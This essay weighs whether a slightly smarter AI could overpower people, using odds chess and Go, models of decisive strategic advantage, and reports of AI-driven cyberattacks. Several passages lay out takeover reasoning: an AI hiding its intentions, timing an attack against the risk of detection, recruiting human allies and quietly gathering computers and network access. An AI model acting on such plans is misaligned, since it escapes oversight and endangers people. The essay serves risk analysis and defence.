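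The price of robots has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI. According to figures that Kording and Marinescu cite, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so the price halved about every 13 years. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots can work through the night, but that does not make the cells they work with divide faster.

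Gwern suggests instead changing the surroundings until the hard problem disappears. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put white lines or barcodes on the floor so that it can always track its position. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on weather by the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Someone who cannot predict a chaotic system might still keep it stable with well-timed pushes.

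This answers the claim that a better thinker must fail wherever it can't predict what will happen. But control takes more than an idea. Forecasts have improved greatly in the decades since von Neumann's lecture, yet nobody can steer a storm. The warehouse is easier to control because its owner can paint lines on the floor without asking anyone. An AI that owned no warehouse would first have to get permission, money or control of the building, and the people who already had those things could paint the same lines for their own robots.

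## Better thinking against greater resources in chess

People who faced a slightly more intelligent system would begin with most of the money, machines and soldiers. Whether these would make up for the system's better thinking depends on how much skill a given amount of resources can replace. Chess players can measure this in their game because strong players often give weaker ones piece odds, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. If two unequal players each score 50 per cent when the stronger one starts without a knight, the knight is worth the difference between their ratings.

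### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested how much extra material a casual player needs to beat a program far stronger than any human. The blogger was rated about 1,100 and the program, Stockfish 14, about 3,549. The Elo formula gives a player with that disadvantage one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its bishops, each side won two games. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one, a success rate of about 2 per cent.

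The winning method was to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3. With queen odds the amateur starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once all the bishops and knights have been traded, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and the program has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook is worth less than 5 pawns in practice because it stays in the corner for much of the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

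The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, because one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. But the amateur can win with an extra queen, and titotal concluded that some imbalances of resources are too great for any intelligence to overcome. A less intelligent AI that people control might therefore defeat a more intelligent, uncontrolled one. titotal does not say how large the imbalance would have to be outside chess, except that people would need far more than a 30 per cent lead in numbers.

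### What a piece is worth

How much a handicap helps depends on who receives it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated which players would break even at knight odds in fairly quick games.

| Rating of the player without a knight | Rating of an opponent who breaks even | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 points |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 points |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 points |
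| 1,100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman thinks the knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master (roughly 2,400). It is worth perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. Beginners lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one seldom decides the game, whereas a master can keep the extra knight and use it to win.

Ordinary games between people give similar values. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) analysed about 3 million games from the website Lichess, adjusting for the players' ratings. Being a knight ahead during a game was worth 195 rating points, a bishop 214, a rook 311 and a queen 650.

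These values show that a slight lead in skill is worth little in chess. Pav found that an extra pawn was worth 68 Elo points and that moving first, as White, was worth 14. A 5 per cent lead in strength, or about 8 Elo points, is therefore worth about an eighth of a pawn, and less than the advantage of moving first. If a player with that lead over a master started without a knight, and the knight was worth 1,000 Elo points, the Elo formula predicts that the player would score about one point in 300 games.

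But these values do not fit titotal's results. If a queen is worth 650 points, a player rated 1,100 with an extra queen should break even with someone rated 1,750, but titotal scored 90 per cent against a program rated 3,549. By the Elo formula, that makes the queen worth about 2,800 points. The formula is crude over such large gaps, but something was also wrong with the way Stockfish played.

### A program that expected perfect replies

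Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will also play the best moves. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer a confusing position to a simple one, and it let titotal trade pieces. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that strong human players handle such positions differently. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once reached a rating of about 2,500 on Chess.com while giving away his queen in every game. Stockfish would easily beat Nakamura in an even match, but he was probably better than Stockfish at beating amateurs when playing without a queen.

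Searching further ahead can even make such a program worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a program at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With an ordinary search, more calculation also finds better replies for the imagined opponent, so the program prepares for someone stronger than the player it faces. Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops improving the opponent's replies after a set amount of calculation. It then samples from the mixture of good and bad replies found so far, while still looking for better moves of its own.

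| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Examining 25 times as many positions lowered the win rate from 35 to 25 per cent with the ordinary search, but raised it from 58 to 82 per cent with Joshi's method. More thinking helped only with a realistic model of the opponent.

Volunteers from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, have built several programs for odds chess. They start with a strong network and train it further on games in which it plays a piece down against a network that imitates human play. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each version needs between 100,000 and 500,000 such games. He runs the programs on his home computers and supplies most of the figures about them, though anyone can look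 up their games on Lichess.

### Leela against masters

The first of these specialised networks appeared in 2024. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reported that the network scored 83 per cent at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The best earlier result against grandmasters at that time control was 33 per cent, by the program Komodo Dragon. If the opponents were equally strong, that is an improvement of about 400 rating points.

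The table gives the main results since then. The pace is the starting time for each player plus the time added after every move.

| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponents | Pace | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| From February 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
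| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world, but the knight-odds match was one-sided. He still did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that other players in the world top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura said he would win easily at rook odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost that match too, although he had drawn a match at queen odds in even faster games.

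The Jerusalem games are better evidence about skill, because the players had hours to think and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela ran on two home computers, played up to 12 games at once on one of them, and moved at blitz speed. Leela still won 9 of its 17 rook-odds games against titled players and lost only 3.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it started without its queen and its opponent without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then let players add a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2,700,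 won the prize. He scored 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day.

Xiong's result shows that a top player can win at this handicap, but is weak evidence that he is the favourite. If he and Leela had been evenly matched and no games had ended in draws, he would have scored at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. He was also the most successful of many who tried. Kaufman opened another challenge on 21 March, with Leela giving up both knights, and expected only someone about as strong as Xiong to win it. No result seems to have appeared by early December.

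### How a program wins from behind

Leela reverses titotal's method by avoiding equal trades, even when the alternative is objectively worse. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* adds that Leela chooses unusual pawn structures, with which people have little experience. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish some of these moves. The grandmaster Sadler observes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing a few more pawns.

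With a rook or queen missing, Leela cannot win against someone who makes no mistakes, so it keeps the position complicated until its opponent overlooks something. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis by one of its regular opponents, compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, measured against Stockfish's moves. Some people lost with accuracies of 90 to 92 per cent.

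This way of playing has weaknesses. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition because its settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 per cent. One member of Kaufman's forum, rated about 2,080, drew five of 14 blitz games at rook odds. In some of the draws, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth for dozens of moves. He lost the other nine games, but a player who only has to avoid losing has an easier task than one who has to win.

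### More time to think

Longer games helped people playing Leela at rook odds by about 600 rating points. Leela's performance rating, the rating at which its results would be typical, was 2,909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2,321 in the longer games in Jerusalem.

The size of the difference is plausible. In a 60-move game, the blitz pace gives each player 5 minutes and the Jerusalem pace gives 120, or 24 times as much. Kaufman estimates that tripling a human player's time adds roughly 200 points to their strength. At that rate, 24 times as much time would add about 580.

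The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If these players were, Leela's performance rating should be higher than 2,321. Against the titled players it was 2,417, which reduces the gap to about 490 points. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the usual gap between blitz and slow chess at about 500.

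Time helps people so much in these games because Leela depends on their errors. The tactics it won with in Jerusalem were complex, but masters could usually have spotted them with enough time. Leela also gains from extra time, but perhaps less than people do. In Joshi's experiment, examining 25 times as many positions was worth about 200 points, though that was at queen odds against a different opponent. A slower pace would therefore probably favour people even if Leela used the extra time too.

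One critic objected that blitz proves nothing because people blunder so easily. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that he expected Leela's performance to fall by several hundred points in slow games, and that its opponents lost partly through simple blunders and partly because Leela outplayed them. Blitz does exaggerate what a clever player can do with few resources, but most of the masters in Jerusalem did not win even with an extra rook and plenty of time.

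### Extra stones in Go

Go has a finer scale of handicaps than chess, because the weaker player can begin with two, three or more extra stones. In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader estimated that the Go program KataGo could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer replied that the handicap was more like two stones at tournament pace, and perhaps three or four against weaker professionals or in very fast games.

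Two stones are a small lead in Go, where each side usually places more than a hundred. The best human players almost never beat KataGo in even games without exploiting a flaw in its play, but the gap between them is small when measured in handicap stones. A large advantage in even games can therefore disappear when the weaker player starts with slightly more resources.

The developer warned, however, that KataGo had little practice at exploiting human mistakes. He thought strong human players were better than KataGo at giving handicaps of more than six stones to much weaker players. A program that practised against simulated human opponents, as Leela did, might be able to give the best human players a handicap of more than two stones.

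### How large a lead is enough

A large enough lead in resources still beats better thinking. After several failed attempts, a near-beginner who had played about 15 ordinary games beat a version of Leela that started without its bishops and knights. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at the slow pace, an international master can score evenly against Leela with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster with an extra knight.

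But most people badly misjudged how large a material lead a human would need to beat a chess program. In November 2020, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Komodo beat Nakamura with two pawns missing. Less than five years later, Leela beat him with a rook missing. Kaufman wrote of such odds, "We keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". In 2023, an amateur rated 1,100 found it easy to beat Stockfish at queen odds. By March 2025, according to Kaufman's figures in the comments on titotal's essay, a player needed a rating between 2,300 and 2,400 to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz.

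These estimates all understated what a better player could do, because they relied on programs that nobody had yet trained to play from behind. The current figures have the same weakness, so any estimate of the resources people would need to be safe from a much more intelligent AI should include a wide margin.

This lesson applies much less to a slight lead. Leela can give a rook to a master because it is vastly stronger than the master in an even game. No result suggests that a player 5 per cent stronger than a master could do so, and the measured value of that lead is an eighth of a pawn. Special training might help a slightly stronger player create confusion, but a master could get special training too. Xiong said that many fast games against Leela at queen odds had helped him win the prize.

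People also have to be able to use their resources. Kaufman values a rook in the starting position at 4 rather than the textbook 5, on a scale where a knight is worth 3, because the rook takes so long to join the game. A country's factories might similarly contribute little to a conflict that lasted only a few days.

### What chess leaves out

Chess is a poor model of a conflict between people and an AI. It leaves out some factors that favour the more intelligent side and others that favour the side with more resources.

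- Both players see the whole board. Hidden information generally favours the better thinker, who can infer more and deceive more. It also makes the outcome less certain. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro's best move wins at once at least half the time but otherwise leaves it three points of material down.
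- Both players know that the game has begun. An AI could cooperate until it was in a strong position, which favours the AI if people can't detect its intentions.
- Nobody can invent a new piece. New technology favours the more intelligent side, as long as that side can get the laboratories and factories to develop it.
- Pieces never change sides. Alliances could favour either side, since an AI might turn people against each other, while people might have other AIs to help them.
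- Except when a pawn is promoted, players cannot gain material during the game. If they could, the poorer side would have a chance to catch up. One of titotal's readers noted that people regularly beat the computer opponents in strategy games that receive extra resources. But if both sides' resources grew at the same rate, the richer side would keep its lead.
- Players take turns. In most real conflicts a fast AI could act many times before people responded, which favours the AI.
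- No usual handicap is as large as the lead that people might have. They could control an AI's electricity and the computers it runs on, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm.
- Leela could practise against imitation people. An AI could not rehearse a conflict with a whole society so accurately, which favours people.

Some of titotal's readers suggested repeating the experiment with StarCraft, a strategy game in which both sides act at the same time, gather resources and see only part of the map. Researchers could vary the starting resources while limiting the program to the number of actions per minute a human can manage. They could then raise that limit to measure how much of its advantage comes from speed.

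## What makes an advantage decisive

A chess player who is 5 per cent stronger than an opponent will still lose almost half of their games if there are no draws, so a slight advantage is far from decisive. Whether it could ever be enough to prevail depends partly on what counts as prevailing.

### Domination and catastrophe

The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI has such an advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to withstand every later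 attack.

The researcher Kaj Sotala thinks an AI could be extremely dangerous without meeting Bostrom's definition. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a risk of catastrophe, meaning serious harm across the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI could have such an advantage and still lose. Sotala notes that some people have had one for decades, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence.

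The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 shows the difference between being able to dominate the world and being able to do great harm. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader of Bostrom's book argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can know who was right, but a long bombing campaign could have killed millions of people either way.

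Even if the argument for a slight advantage is correct and the system has no decisive advantage, it might still have a major one. Sotala argues that an AI would need only a few "crucial capabilities" for a major advantage, such as manipulating people, breaking into computers or making biological weapons. The better the defences, the better it would have to be at these things. A system 5 per cent better at them than the best human experts would be dangerous mainly because the experts already are. Most of those experts don't want to cause a catastrophe, so the system's aims would matter more than its extra 5 per cent.

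### Beating one opponent and beating all of them

In a simple model, a slight lead falls far short of domination. Suppose that each side's chance of winning a contest is proportional to its strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that an AI of strength 1.05 must win ten independent contests, each against an opponent of strength 1, to survive. It has about a 51% chance of winning each contest, but only about a 0.12% chance of winning all ten.

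| How they fight | Chance that the AI beats at least one opponent | Chance that it beats all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, and winning brings no new strength | 51% | 0.12% |
| One at a time, and the AI takes over each loser's strength | 51% | 9.5% |
| All ten together against the AI | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An AI with no lead would have almost the same chances, 50 per cent instead of 51 and 9.1 per cent instead of 9.5. Taking over the losers' strength after a win matters much more, because it makes total victory about 77 times as likely.

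In this model, opponents who pool their strength cannot push the AI's chance of beating everyone below 9.5 per cent. But they stop it from destroying one of them half the time, so an alliance may protect people better against a catastrophe than against domination. In reality, alliances are less reliable, since members may quarrel or hope that others will do the fighting, and conquerors often struggle to use what they have captured.

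A project that starts small needs an enormous lead to compete with the whole world on resources alone. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of the world's output. Stealing the rest might be difficult. Christiano thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm steal theirs.

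He made an exception for sudden change. If AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90 per cent of them. But this would happen only if others were slow to see the change coming.

Other readers cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics replied that many local people had joined the Spaniards and that European diseases had killed many of their enemies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also recruit human allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. His answer is a good reason not to assume that people would all be on the same side. But the conquests do not show that slightly better thinking would be enough, because the Spaniards also had steel weapons, horses and immunity to the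 diseases they brought.

### When a slight lead is enough

A small advantage can be decisive when the best competitor wins everything. If every company hires only the best adviser available, and can tell which one that is, a system that is 5 per cent better gets all the contracts, even though its rivals' advice is almost as good. It could still lose them if a rival became better and the companies were free to switch.

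Repetition can also make a slight lead decisive if it happens before anyone reacts. A player with a 5 per cent lead is almost certain to be ahead after 9,100 games, which take 25 years at one game a day but about two and a half hours at one a second.

Some tasks require a level of skill below which effort achieves nothing. A burglar who can open safes up to a difficulty of 100 gets nothing from one rated 102. If the burglar becomes 5 per cent better, they get everything in it. But the improvement makes no difference to safes rated 90 or 110. Among many safes of varying difficulty, a slightly better burglar can open only slightly more. A threshold therefore makes a small lead decisive only if a safe within the narrow range that the lead covers contains something of overwhelming value.

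### When it is not enough

Being slightly better gives a side only a small edge in a single contest that depends heavily on luck. In the model above, an AI with a 5 per cent lead that makes one attempt to seize power from one equally well-equipped opponent fails almost half the time. Most people would be too cautious to take that gamble. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes Bostrom's argument that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI with different goals might not be.

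An AI might also act on poor odds because it expects them to get worse. Suppose it would succeed with probability *p* if it acted now and *q* if it spent longer preparing, and that *r* is the chance that someone stops it or a rival acts first. If success is all it cares about, waiting is better only when

(1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success if it attacks now and a 40 per cent chance if it waits and no other AI acts first. If there is an 80 per cent chance that another will act first, waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance of success, so it would attack now. Sotala imagines many AIs reasoning like this, each attacking with little hope of success because it fears that another will act first. People might defeat every one of them and still suffer enormous losses.

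Better monitoring lowers an AI's chance of completing a long plan, but also gives it a reason to act sooner. An AI that runs a 1 per cent risk of discovery each week has a 59 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year and a 35 per cent chance for two. People still benefit from better monitoring if an AI that acts early is much weaker than one that waits. Monitoring is most useful when it can also stop the AI it finds.

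Finally, people can use AI too. If theirs is nearly as good as the system they face, that system's lead over unaided experts is irrelevant. In the Bradley–Terry model, if resources multiply strength, an opponent as skilled as the best experts but with twice the resources has a strength of 2, and the AI has a 34 per cent chance of beating it. It is uncertain whether people's AI would use their resources this well, and it would also have to be loyal to them.

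### Barak and Edelman on long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and people who use AI for short-term tasks. They count designing a bridge or writing a program as short-term because people can judge the result as soon as it exists. A strategy for increasing a country's income over a generation is long-term because nobody can judge it confidently until people have carried it out.

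An AI that wants to take control needs a long-term plan. Barak and Edelman accept that such an AI may exist, and that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But they think it will have much less of an advantage in long-term strategy, because the world becomes more uncertain the further ahead anyone looks. Beyond some point, an elaborate forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. The calculation about weather forecasts illustrates how little a slight improvement helps. If errors double every two days, starting with errors 5 per cent smaller extends the forecast by only about three and a half hours.

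Barak and Edelman imagine two companies that both use AI engineers. The first has a human chief executive who takes advice from AIs, asks for their reasons and checks whether each decision improves sales or market share. The second has an AI chief executive whose strategy has no simple explanation and pays off only if the company follows it for years. They doubt that the second company would do much better than the first, or that a sensible board would trust its chief executive blindly.

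Their evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite Swedish army tests in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. But medical schools choose students largely by exam results, while leaders also need other traits, so the gap does not show that intelligence helps less with long-term decisions.

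Sotala had answered an earlier version of the argument from unpredictability in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that prediction has limits but objects that people may be nowhere near them. This is a strong reply if the AI is far more intelligent than people, but a weaker one if its lead is slight, because it would then be only slightly closer to those limits than people are.

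A stronger objection is that a long-term goal may not require a long-term forecast. An AI that wanted power in ten years could spend each month acquiring money, computers and access to other people's systems, which are useful in almost any future. It could check its progress monthly and change course. Each of these steps is a short-term task, the kind at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

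Barak and Edelman allow that an AI with long-term plans could also use short-term AI. If both sides are equally good at the short-term work, the outcome depends mainly on who has more resources and who can interfere with whom. People start with far more resources, so Barak and Edelman's optimism is reasonable for an AI only slightly more intelligent than humans. But this depends on people noticing the AI's gains and being willing to use their own tools against it.

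One reader objected, correctly, that an AI needs only one strategy that people cannot counter. But the AI must also identify that strategy before trying it, and the unpredictability that hampers human planners makes this difficult for the AI too.

Part of the essay is out of date. When Barak and Edelman wrote it, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, and they expected long delays between actions and rewards to remain a serious obstacle. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach the leading models much of what they can do, including tasks that take people several days. But these tasks are still far shorter than the multi-year campaigns Barak and Edelman had in mind.

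### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put less weight on prediction and more on control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they divide intelligence into capability and power, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is very advanced. An AI might devise a brilliant plan for running a hospital, but it cannot dismiss a doctor unless somebody gives it the authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through choices made by people and institutions.

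In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor show that institutions can be slow to make those choices. They examined about 50 uses of software that helps officials or companies make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, although more powerful ones had long been available. Epic sold hospitals a more complex program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

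Organisations can also limit a system's power after adopting it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends methods including audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what it needs for its task. People do not have to outthink the system at everything to use these measures, just as a bank manager does not have to be better at mathematics than a clerk to control who has a key to the vault.

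The most serious reply is that people may give an AI power voluntarily. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. Sotala gives several reasons why people might release an AI or put it in charge, including competition, confidence in its safety and desperation. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a company but has power in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

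Distinguishing capability from power shows where people could lose control, but not that they will keep it. A slightly better system can gain a lot of power if institutions always choose the best adviser and gradually lose the ability to work without one, but much less if they keep several advisers and staff who can check the advice. People can take back power they have delegated more easily than power that someone has seized, as long as they act before they depend on the system completely.

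### A million competent workers

Focusing on a system a few per cent more intelligent than people draws attention away from one that is no more intelligent than a good professional but runs in a million copies. If each copy worked around the clock at ten times human speed, together they would do as many hours of work as 42 million people working 40-hour weeks. Answers that were 5 per cent better, or a genius in every field, would increase the amount of work done by far less.

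Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, based on faster thinking, many minds working together, and better thinking. Barak and Edelman argue that once a system can perform any computation, the resources of the whole system limit it more than the quality of each part. They use this argument to cast doubt on a second leap in intelligence, beyond the human level. But it also suggests that a million ordinary minds that shared everything they learned could be formidable.

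Copies of an AI can matter a lot in a search for a rare success. Suppose that each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success.

| Searcher | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 63% |
| 5% more likely to succeed at each attempt | 100 | 65% |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 99.996% |

Copies of the same model are not independent, so a million copies that cannot understand a problem may all fail in the same way. When a task requires a minimum level of ability, better thinking may be the only way to reach it. Copies become valuable once the system can succeed at least occasionally.

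Coordination helps a large group only if its members can divide the work and combine the results. Copies of an AI begin with the same knowledge and can pass on everything they learn, whereas people forget things and keep secrets from colleagues. But the copies also share any weakness, so one trick like the one that beat KataGo would work against all of them. A hostile plan is also harder to hide when more copies are involved. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan each day, a single copy would stay undetected for about 27 years on average, while a million copies would reveal it about 100 times a day.

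The copies also need hardware. An AI that controlled a tenth of the available chips would face opponents who could run nine times as many copies of an equally good model. A slight lead in intelligence would not make up for that in most tasks. If the AI controlled most of the chips, it might not need a lead in intelligence.

### Computer attacks without new ideas

Attacks on computers are a useful test because software is easy to copy and few of the steps involve waiting for something physical to happen. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks by AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps. The tools that direct these agents were originally meant for companies testing their own defences.

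*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave typical attackers only abilities that were already available to them. According to the NCSC, good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

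So the danger grew mainly because attackers became faster, cheaper and more persistent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blamed weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long. Many organisations had in effect relied on attackers having too little time to look for these weaknesses. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

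This supports the sceptics' view that familiar defences can work against an attacker with no better ideas. It also shows that a system can do a lot of damage without outthinking its victims. However, the agents' persistence made them so noisy that defenders could easily detect them. The NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

Horne said that AI was also helping defenders, with developers finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But attackers and defenders with equally capable AI do not necessarily benefit equally. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes an argument for this by the NCSC's David Chismon. An attacker's program can check whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. A defender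 often has no clear sign of success and has to change systems that people are using. A mistaken change could shut down the business just as an attack could, so a person has to weigh each one.

This asymmetry between attackers and defenders probably matters more than being a few per cent more intelligent. It makes it easier for attackers to find a way into a network, but that doesn't mean they can stay there or gain control of anything outside it.

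A system can cross a threshold suddenly, as a test in December showed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models broke in during every completed run. All three had their cyber safeguards switched off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports 11 successes for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median cost of $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra.

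The change from no successes to complete success does not show how much more intelligent the newer models are. The improvement needed could have been small or large, depending on how far Sol was below the threshold. Once a model can succeed, though, the number of attacks matters again, and at $168 each, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000.

Zero Energy had no security staff to notice or respond to the attack. The models also had more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. The NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, but expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks.

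Taking over some company networks would fall far short of world domination, but it could contribute to a major advantage if the networks controlled something essential, such as a power supply, and the attacks came faster than people could repair the damage. AISI reports that the models also did original security research during the test, so the November finding that attackers were using only familiar weaknesses may not hold for long.

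Freely available models are about four to six months behind the best ones, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. If they do, a single AI is less likely to keep a decisive lead in computer attacks, but many more people will have the means to cause serious harm. The NCSC has advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to install security updates on the rest within hours.
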